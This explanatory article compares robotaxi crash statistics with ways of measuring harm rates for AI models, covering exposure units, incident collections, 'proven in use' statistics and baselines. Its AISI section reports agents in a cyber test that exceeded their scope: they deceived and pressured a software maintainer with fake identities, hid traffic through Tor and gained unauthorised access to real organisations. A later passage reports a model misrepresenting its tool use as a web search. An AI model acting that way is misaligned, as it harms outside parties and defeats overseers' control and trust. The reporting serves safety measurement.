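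IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it lacked mileage for Cruise and Zoox. In the reports from 2021 to 2024, it judged that 89 Waymo crashes, 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Waymo's 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.3 per million miles. Cruise's 50 crashes would give a rate of one per million miles if its cars had driven 50 million miles, but ten per million if they had driven 5 million.

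When mileage data are missing, researchers sometimes estimate exposure from a type of crash that the technology should not affect. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this would work for driverless cars, which can affect every type of crash. It would be simpler to collect the mileage, and in an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) proposed that companies report it every month by location. NHTSA received 14 comments on the order and left it unchanged, saying that most of the proposed changes would alter the order's scope and nature. NHTSA is also planning a rule, listed in the regulatory agenda of OMB, the White House budget office, that would identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes. For now, the mileage available for calculating crash rates depends on what each company chooses to disclose.

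### Why each element is harder for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no single task. One user wants a recipe, and another wants an agent to spend the day rewriting a company's software. The task also determines what counts as a failure. The same list of dangerous drug doses that correctly answers a nurse's question could be deadly for someone in crisis.

The harms are just as varied, from bad advice to fraud, and they may appear late, affect someone other than the user, or never be noticed. Someone who follows bad tax advice may learn of the mistake two years later, or not at all if the tax office misses it. The victim of a scam sees the message but not the conversation in which a model helped to write it. Even when the harm is visible, it can be hard to tell whether the model caused it, since the user might have made the same mistake without help.

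No one is well placed to record all this. The developer may have a record of the conversation but rarely learns what the user did next. The user knows what happened but may not connect it with the model, and usually has no duty to report it. If the model's weights are public, people can run it on their own computers, and the developer sees neither the harm nor the use.

Unlike robotaxi passengers, users also share responsibility, because they choose the request, decide whether to trust the answer and give an agent its permissions. Crash statistics avoid arguments about blame by counting every crash a car is in, including those where another driver hits it from behind. That works because physical contact shows whether a car was involved. But if analysts counted every harm involving a model, they would have to include ordinary office errors in any document it helped to write.

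### One hundred harms, three denominators

A message, a conversation and a day-long agent run are different amounts of use, so the unit used to calculate a harm rate can change which system looks safer. Suppose that two models each cause 100 equally serious harms in a month. Model A averages 20 replies per completed task, while Model B averages 2.5. Model B also has fewer users, who give it much more work.

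| Unit of exposure | Model A | Model B | A's harm rate | B's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20 million | 5 million | 5 per million | 20 per million |
| Users | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| Completed tasks | 1 million | 2 million | 100 per million | 50 per million |

Model A looks four times as safe per reply and twice as safe per user, but Model B looks twice as safe per completed task. All three calculations are correct. A company with a fixed amount of work to do should care most about the rate per task. A health authority that wants to know how many people are at risk would start with the rate per user, but it would also have to check whether a few users suffered most of the harm.

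The rate per reply is also the easiest to manipulate. If Model B's developer split each reply into five short ones, the rate would fall from 20 per million to 4, below Model A's, without making anyone safer. Counting completed tasks avoids this problem, but someone has to decide when a task is complete. An agent may also do its worst damage during a task it never finishes, in which case the numerator would include the harm but the denominator would omit the task.

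None of these units is close to proportional to expected loss, which is the insurers' first test. An agent with access to a bank account can do more damage in one step than a chatbot can in thousands of replies about recipes. Hours of agent activity or the number of actions an agent cannot undo might track the risk more closely, but developers would have to agree on how to count them.

### Collections of failures without a count of uses

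Most public evidence on AI harm consists of incidents that journalists, researchers or users happened to notice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, is a major source. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the database, social media and news sites, and kept 68 conversations with chatbots and similar systems. In each one, a substantial part of the text was public, the evidence was credible, and the failure could harm the organisation that offered the system to users.

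They attribute 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to other technical faults. Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of cases. In one of them, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. In 87% of cases, the main harm to the deployer was to its reputation, and 12% of the failures led the deployer to shut the system down.

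These percentages cover only failures that became public, and there is no count of the conversations that went well. They also depend on whose harm the researchers counted. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scams does no visible harm to the company that runs it, so the case would probably never enter the collection. The 15% figure for deliberate abuse, about ten conversations, is therefore a poor measure of how much harm abuse causes. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards public incidents and warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. But 68 selected cases are not enough to support their conclusion that model flaws are the primary risk for deployers.

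A developer could instead search its own logs with an automated filter, so that the numerator and denominator came from the same source. But the numerator would depend heavily on the filter. When Le Jeune and colleagues tested several filters on the 68 harmful conversations, Perspective flagged 7, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8, and the language model GPT-4o flagged 61. GPT-4o also flagged nearly 8% of the corrected, harmless versions, although it should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations, which don't resemble real failures so closely.

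Legal reporting duties will produce more systematic incident counts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53 generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a narrower category that includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The thresholds differ, so analysts cannot simply add the two sets of reports. Like the federal order for cars, these duties can help expose a dangerous defect, but they do not produce a harm rate, because neither law requires developers to report how much people used the model.

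### Ten runs out of 122

Tests of agents do have a denominator, because the tester decides how many to run. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the results of running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

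Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from the remaining nine runs, all of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rates are therefore 9 in 43 (21%) for Mythos 5, 1 in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 in 44 for the other five models combined. By the rule of three, even 0 in 44 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

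The numerator is also uncertain, because an analyst could reasonably count 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. AISI points out that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one agent's sustained activity. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Confidence intervals calculated as if the 122 runs were independent would therefore be too narrow.

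The test conditions also limit how widely the result applies. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

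Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is one in 47,000 runs, compared with one in 12 at AISI. But Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts to deceive people and other actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's models were also supposed to have no internet access. An agent in a properly sealed environment cannot attack an outside organisation, so including such runs lowers the rate without showing that the agent would behave well if it had the chance. A fairer denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could have reached a real target.

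AISI discovered the behaviour only because its security team noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Its staff then searched the transcripts of all the runs and are now auditing earlier evaluations for similar cases. Ordinary users are likely to miss many more such actions, since even a government laboratory can overlook them in its own tests.

### Rates for narrow uses

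A reasonable reply is that nobody needs one rate for everything a model can do. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients need care first has given it a defined task. The harmful event is the model marking an urgent patient as able to wait, the exposure is the number of patients, and the hospital can record both. A retailer that uses a model to handle refunds can check a sample of decisions against its policy and count the wrong ones. The incidents behind *RealHarm* include one of this kind, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount and the customer paid too much. An airline could measure the rate of such errors per enquiry.

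The hospital must still calculate these rates carefully. If a triage model misses 5 urgent cases among 10,000 patients, it has failed 0.05% of all patients, but if only 100 patients were urgent cases, it has missed 5% of those. The hospital must also follow patients after they leave, because someone it wrongly sends home may fall ill elsewhere. But these are ordinary problems in medical research, and the hospital can solve them far more easily than a developer could track every use of its model.

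With enough of these rates, a developer could try to estimate an overall rate by multiplying each one by that use's share of all conversations and adding the results. But the uses that nobody has measured could cause most of the harm. Suppose that measured uses make up 80% of conversations and cause harm once per 100,000 conversations. If the remaining 20% cause harm 50 times as often, the overall rate is 10.8 per 100,000, and the measured uses account for only 7% of the harm. That remainder would probably include the unusual, private and malicious uses, since those are the hardest to measure.

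The overall rate would also change whenever people changed how they used the model. If triage causes harm ten times as often as refund handling, and its share of use rises from 10% to 30%, the combined rate nearly doubles even though the model is no worse at either. Adding up different harms also requires someone to decide how many wrongly refused refunds are as bad as one missed heart attack.

Even finer categories cannot capture what an agent does outside its assigned task. AISI's agents had a well-defined task, retrieving a flag from a simulated network. A tester who recorded only whether they succeeded would have missed their attempts to deceive software maintainers, which were not part of the task. Similarly, a refund agent could make every refund correctly and still leak a customer's data. Unless the deployer limits what the agent can access, testers have to report both a rate for its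 assigned task and a separate count of everything else it does.

Narrow rates are most useful for tracking change within one use. If a hospital's definitions, follow-up and mix of patients stay much the same, a rise in missed urgent cases after a model update is a good reason to investigate. A developer that publishes several such rates should also publish the share of total use they cover, so readers can see how much is unmeasured.

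## Is use by a billion people evidence of safety?

Popular AI models have been used far more than any robotaxi fleet. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and The Information had put the number just under a billion in late July. Even if each user has one conversation a week, that is 1.2 billion conversations a week, compared with Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles. Conversations and miles aren't directly comparable, but a common and serious danger is unlikely to go unnoticed in a product used this much. If ChatGPT caused a sudden, obvious injury in one conversation in a million, it would hurt 1,200 people every week, and doctors, journalists and lawyers would notice.

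Use by a billion people is good evidence of safety from harms that are severe, quick, visible and easy to trace to the model. If ChatGPT regularly told people to clean their bathrooms with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, hospitals would soon hear the same story from many patients.

The argument is much weaker for harms that look like ordinary misfortune. Suppose 100,000 of the users would die in a typical week anyway, and bad medical advice from the model kills another 100. That would be 5,200 deaths a year, but would raise the weekly total by only 0.1%, less than its normal variation by chance. Each death would also look like the result of the illness the person had asked about. Heavy use is also weak evidence against extremely rare disasters. One that happens on average once in a trillion conversations would take about 16 years to appear at the current rate of use.

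### What engineers mean by "proven in use"

Suppliers of safety equipment often point to a long record without failures. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls assessing a US company's claim that its software was suitable for new nuclear reactors because it had run for decades without failing. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-critical electronics, allows such arguments under the name "proven in use". A supplier can use a component not developed under the standard's rules if its record is good enough.

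The conditions for calling a product proven in use are demanding. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) requires at least a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one, recorded hours of use, and a record of every firmware revision. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* applies the rule of three to a limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Showing that a product meets this limit takes 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 46 million for 99%. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, requires only 70% confidence, which takes 12 million hours.

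*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an imaginary temperature sensor to show that enough hours of use alone do not establish safety. A hundred of these sensors have run for more than half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure. The supplier then changes a minor chip and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat, previously a rare emergency, occurs for a few hours every day. The new chip raises more errors in the heat, the error log overflows, and the software crashes about once every two weeks, when the requirement was at most once in about ten years. The fault had not appeared before because the earlier plants shut down after every heat emergency, and restarting reset the software.

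Ladkin concludes that a record counts only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones and the supplier has detected every failure. Some engineers doubt that this kind of statistics suits software at all. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) answers two of them, Daniels and Tudor, by arguing that their counterexamples break the conditions the statistics require. But those conditions are easy to get wrong, even when following the standard. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the standard's guidance on software statistics as sparse and sometimes misleading.

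ChatGPT comes closest to meeting the condition on exposure, because OpenAI can count the messages it handles. OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products, was processing more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. But neither that figure nor the number of weekly users measures how many tasks people completed.

ChatGPT's record belongs to a series of models, each with only a few months of use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers traffic from August 2025 to March 2026, when users moved from GPT-5 through several successors to GPT-5.4.

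Ordinary use of the product seems to change more slowly, staying fairly stable from one version to the next. When OpenAI used conversations with one model to forecast how the next would behave, changes in what users asked caused less of the error than flaws in reproducing the software around the model. OpenAI warns, however, that a new tool, a major product change or a world event could alter how people use the product.

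### Harms that nobody notices

Detection is the hardest of the conditions to meet. Let *d* be the share of harmful events that somebody notices and reports. If harm occurs at a rate of *λ* per use, reports arrive at a rate of *dλ*. When there are no reports in *n* uses, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of reports, so the bound on the rate of harm is

*λ* ≤ 3/(*dn*).

If people notice only 1% of harmful events, 300 million uses without a report support the same bound as 3 million fully observed uses.

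| Share of harms noticed | Fully observed uses that would be as good | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms at that rate in 300 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 3 |
| 10% | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 |

The last column equals 3/*d* for any *n*. More use without a report lowers the bound on the harm rate, but not the number of people who may already have been harmed unnoticed. At a 1% detection rate, that number could be 300 after either ten million or a billion uses.

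For most harms from AI, nobody knows *d*. NHTSA estimates that *d* is only about 68% even for injury crashes, because the police never learn of the rest. Software failures leave less evidence. Analog Devices points out that people are used to tolerating glitches, that many faults disappear before anyone can reproduce them, and that backup systems can hide a failure completely. With a chatbot, *d* may be close to 100% for the bleach mixture and close to zero for bad tax advice, so a single figure for all harms would mean very little.

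Even when somebody notices a failure, the record of it can mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only the total number of failures, an analyst has to make assumptions about how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad show that these assumptions can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the analyst tries to be cautious. A count of complaints about a chatbot has a similar weakness if it combines refusals of harmless requests with answers that put someone in danger.

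### What developers and outsiders can see

A developer can search its own traffic for misbehaviour instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series of reasoning models, after removing information that identified users. It measured the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use or writing prohibited sexual content, and compared them with forecasts for each model. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI also searched for kinds of misbehaviour it had not thought to list and found one, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

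This is much better evidence than an absence of complaints, but it has limits. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of 1.2 billion users sent only one message a week, behaviour just below that threshold would still occur almost 6,000 times a week. The study left out users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they may use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI measured what the models wrote and did, rather than what happened to people afterwards.

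Outsiders have much less data, because the conversations are private. To see how well an outside auditor could do, OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for fairly common behaviour. But only OpenAI could calculate those errors, because they depend on the true rates in its own traffic, so auditors working alone would not know which forecasts to trust.

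### Does a new version start from zero?

Les Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strictest view in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He argues that any safety claim based on operating hours becomes invalid as soon as someone changes a line of code or one parameter in a neural network. His example is an outage in July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Training a new model changes far more than one parameter, so on this view ChatGPT's record has to start again with every model. The calculator behaviour in GPT-5.1 supports his view, since a good record for GPT-5 would not have ruled it out.

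Taken literally, however, this rule would discard useful evidence. If an engineer has watched one version run safely for years and has good reason to think the next is no worse, they surely know more about the next version than about a new product. Lorenzo Strigini and his colleagues have developed a method for calculating how much more, called conservative Bayesian inference.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only their confidence *θ* that a driverless car's death rate per mile is no higher than an ambitious target *ε*, and a lower limit on that rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one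 that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

Suppose the engineers want to show that the death rate is no higher than *p*. If there have been no deaths, the worst prior puts a probability of *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε*, and the remaining 1 − *θ* on a rate just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* should be at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

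Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and *ε* to a hundredth of that. To reach 95% confidence, engineers then need 69 million miles without a death if they start out 90% sure of meeting the target, and 476 million if they start out 10% sure. The rule of three requires 275 million.

For a new version, the engineers also state their confidence *φ* that it is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven *a* miles and the new one *b* miles, all without a death, and *w* stands for *θ* + *φ* − 1, the lowest justified confidence in the new version is approximately

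*w*(1 − *ε*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [*w*(1 − *ε*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ᵇ].

The three terms in the denominator stand for three possibilities: both versions meet the target, both are slightly too dangerous, or the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. The table shows the results when the old version has driven 69 million miles, *θ* is 90%, and the engineers want 95% confidence.

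| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles without a death that it still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the engineers had strong independent reasons to trust the old version, but their only reason to trust the new one is their belief that it is no worse.

A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point, because it is no evidence against the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made the car dangerous. By this formula, engineers who are 80% sure that the new version is no worse must drive it at least 160 million miles, however far the old one has driven. The old record can be enough by itself only if they are at least 95.5% sure.

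This matters for a chatbot with a billion users, because a developer cannot use the old model's huge record to tell whether the new model is worse. The developer has to compare the two, and the new model may turn out to be worse. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in most categories. These behaviours were not severe accidents, but they show that a developer can't assume a newer model is no worse.

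A popular model builds up its own record quickly. With 1.2 billion users having one conversation a week each, it would reach three million conversations in about 25 minutes. A change of version is therefore a small obstacle to detecting immediate and obvious harms, although the public takes the risk while the evidence comes in. It is a large obstacle to detecting slow harms, such as those from bad tax advice, because the developer will probably have replaced the model several times before they come to light.

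Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest a more modest claim than a bound on the accident rate. They calculate the chance of having no accident over a limited amount of future use, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will cause none in the next year. As safe operation accumulates, the claim can cover more future use, but a growing fleet gets through that use sooner. Their basic calculation assumes a constant chance of an accident, so an update can undermine it too. Salako and Muhammad cite more recent work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on carrying evidence across a change when engineers can argue that the change was an improvement.

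### A billion conversations about something else

The total also hides how unevenly people use a model. Suppose one conversation in a million involves an unusual and dangerous situation, such as a user with a rare medical condition asking which drugs are safe to combine. That would be 1,200 of the 1.2 billion conversations in a week. If no conversation that week led to harm, and somebody would have noticed any harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be one in 400 million for all conversations but one in 400 for the dangerous ones. Another billion conversations about recipes and homework would lower the first bound without changing the second.

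The same applies to tools. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and Codex, its coding agent, had more than 2 million, or about one for every 450 ChatGPT users. Codex can change files and run programs, so a good record in ordinary chat is very weak evidence of how much damage it might do. If a developer lets a chatbot make bank payments and 10,000 people try this in the first week without a problem, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 3,300, even if a billion people have used the chatbot for years. For others to judge such a record, the developer would have to report how often people had used the payment tool since it was added and how the developer would have found out if a payment went wrong.

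## Which baseline should an AI system be compared with?

Once a developer has measured how often its system causes harm, it needs a baseline to tell whether the rate is high or low. For a driverless car the obvious baseline is human drivers, but that group can be defined in several ways. It could include everyone on the road, even people who are drunk or looking at their phones, or only drivers who are sober and attentive. The drivers could be in the cars people own now, or in new ones with automatic emergency braking.

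### The insurance institute's comparison

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, used everyone on the road as its baseline. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or involved no real crash, which left 736.

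Throughout that period, operators had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the 736, as reportable. Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

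| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9. Across all four areas, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. That figure leaves out seven crashes in which the severity of any injuries was unknown, but if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, although that difference could be due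 to chance.

The weakest part of the method is the judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Counting only the definite cases would leave Waymo with 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. The researchers rejected 308 crashes of driverless Waymo cars as too minor, and the two rates would be equal if 139 of those (45%) should have been counted. The researchers surely misjudged some crashes, but probably not that many.

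### How well the two sides match

The human figures come from police records and federal traffic estimates for the same urban areas, which are much larger than the parts where Waymo operates. Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco, but the human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other nearby cities. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's own baseline for San Francisco is higher, at 6.71, because Waymo adjusts for neighbourhood and unreported crashes. The two analyses cover different years, but that can't explain most of a fivefold difference. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 76% below the human rate by Teoh and colleagues' baseline and 90% below it by Waymo's.

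Road type also complicates the comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) objects that Waymo's cars kept off highways, where crash rates are usually lower. The study largely deals with this by excluding freeways from the human figures too. But 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Crashes on slower streets should be less serious, so this may account for part of the reduction in injuries. We can't tell how much, because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. The lack of detailed mileage data also makes it hard to interpret TechSpot's observation that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41%, compared with 27%), since robotaxis may do more of their driving at night.

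The institute also compared Waymo's passenger cars with vehicles of every kind, although passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, matched vehicle types, road types and locations more closely. Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do, and because their methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

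### Better drivers and newer cars

None of this matching removes impaired drivers from the baseline. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare Waymo either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. They also say that beating the average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

Police records don't show how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted, so a rate for attentive drivers has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and crash five times as often per mile as everyone else. Suppose also that modern safety equipment prevents 20% of crashes. Waymo's advantage would then depend on the baseline as follows:

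| Baseline | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, as measured | 4.06 | 68% |
| All drivers, in new cars | 3.25 | 61% |
| Attentive drivers, in today's cars | 2.90 | 56% |
| Attentive drivers, in new cars | 2.32 | 45% |

Only the first row is a measurement. The other rows depend on assumptions, but these would have to be extreme to remove the difference between Waymo and attentive drivers. If impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles, they would have to crash about 23 times as often as attentive drivers for attentive drivers to match Waymo.

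Each row is useful for a different decision. A city that wants to know how robotaxis will affect its crash total should start with all drivers, because those are the people robotaxis replace. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi should compare it with attentive drivers. An engineer who wants to know what the automation adds to a modern car with good brakes and sensors should use the new cars as the baseline.

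UK law uses a standard of conduct instead. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. No crash rate exists for such drivers, because the police don't record who was careful and competent before a crash. But assessors can ask what such a driver would have done in a given situation, much as Waymo does with its hypothetical attentive driver. This can expose faults that a crash rate misses. For example, a careful and competent driver would have stayed out of the closed freeway lanes that Waymo cars entered without hitting anyone.

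### Who or what would a model replace?

A general-purpose model has many more possible baselines than a car, because people use it in place of so many different things.

| Compare the model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| A professional | whether people who now pay an expert would get worse help |
| An unaided layperson | whether the model helps someone who has nothing else to turn to |
| A person with a search engine | what the model adds to information that is already easy to find |
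| The previous model | whether the update made things better or worse |
| A rival's model | whether withholding this model would change what people can do |
| No service at all | how much harm the service adds or prevents, given what its users would otherwise do |

The last comparison is usually the hardest, because it requires knowing what people would do without the service. Suppose that, in difficult medical cases, a model's advice leads to a dangerous decision 4% of the time, compared with 2% for doctors, 5% for people using a search engine, and 10% for people who guess. The model is then twice as dangerous as a doctor but less than half as dangerous as guessing.

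If 20% of the model's users would otherwise have seen a doctor, 50% would have searched and 30% would have guessed, their combined error rate without the model would be 5.9%, so the model helps on average. But if 60% would have seen a doctor, 30% would have searched and 10% would have guessed, the rate would be 3.7%, and the same model makes things slightly worse. So even a developer that measured its model's error rate perfectly might not know whether the model does more harm than good, unless it also asked users what they would have done instead.

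### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For misuse, the baseline is what a malicious person could do without the model. Researchers call the improvement a model gives someone "uplift" and the extra risk from releasing it "marginal risk". A model's correct answer to a question about viruses does not establish either, because the person might have found the answer online or might be unable to use it in a laboratory.

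Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants worked independently for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions.

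The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. The other group could use the same websites, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the models' safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

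This baseline is a much closer match than any IIHS could build for cars. Both groups worked in the same laboratory building during the same weeks, and access to the models was assigned at random, so the results did not need adjusting for differences between the people.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to detect even a large effect, so this result doesn't show that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. Because the internet group succeeded so rarely, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

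On the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with no uplift. The most likely explanation is a modest benefit, and an increase much above a factor of 2.6 is improbable for these people and these models.

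The models dated from mid-2025. They included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 becoming available on the 28th of the 39 working days, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Many participants also made limited use of the models. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could complete a real project. It also provides little evidence about uplift for experts, who can spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

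### Fixed and moving baselines in safety policies

Developers' safety policies use several of these baselines to decide when a model needs stronger protection. A model reaches one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The baseline for a novel-weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found other baselines. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, Amazon uses public research and existing tools such as internet search, and xAI compares its models' hacking ability with that of a human professional.

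A baseline's date matters a great deal. If each new model gives attackers 20% more uplift than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after five releases uplift is about 2.5 times as high. A baseline fixed at 2021 would show the whole increase. Amazon's wording gives no date, so "existing tools" could come to include last year's chatbots. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that fewer and fewer people live under the conditions it describes, and Hong and colleagues had to recreate such conditions with firewalls.

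### A rival's model as the baseline

Some policies also depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive.

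Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

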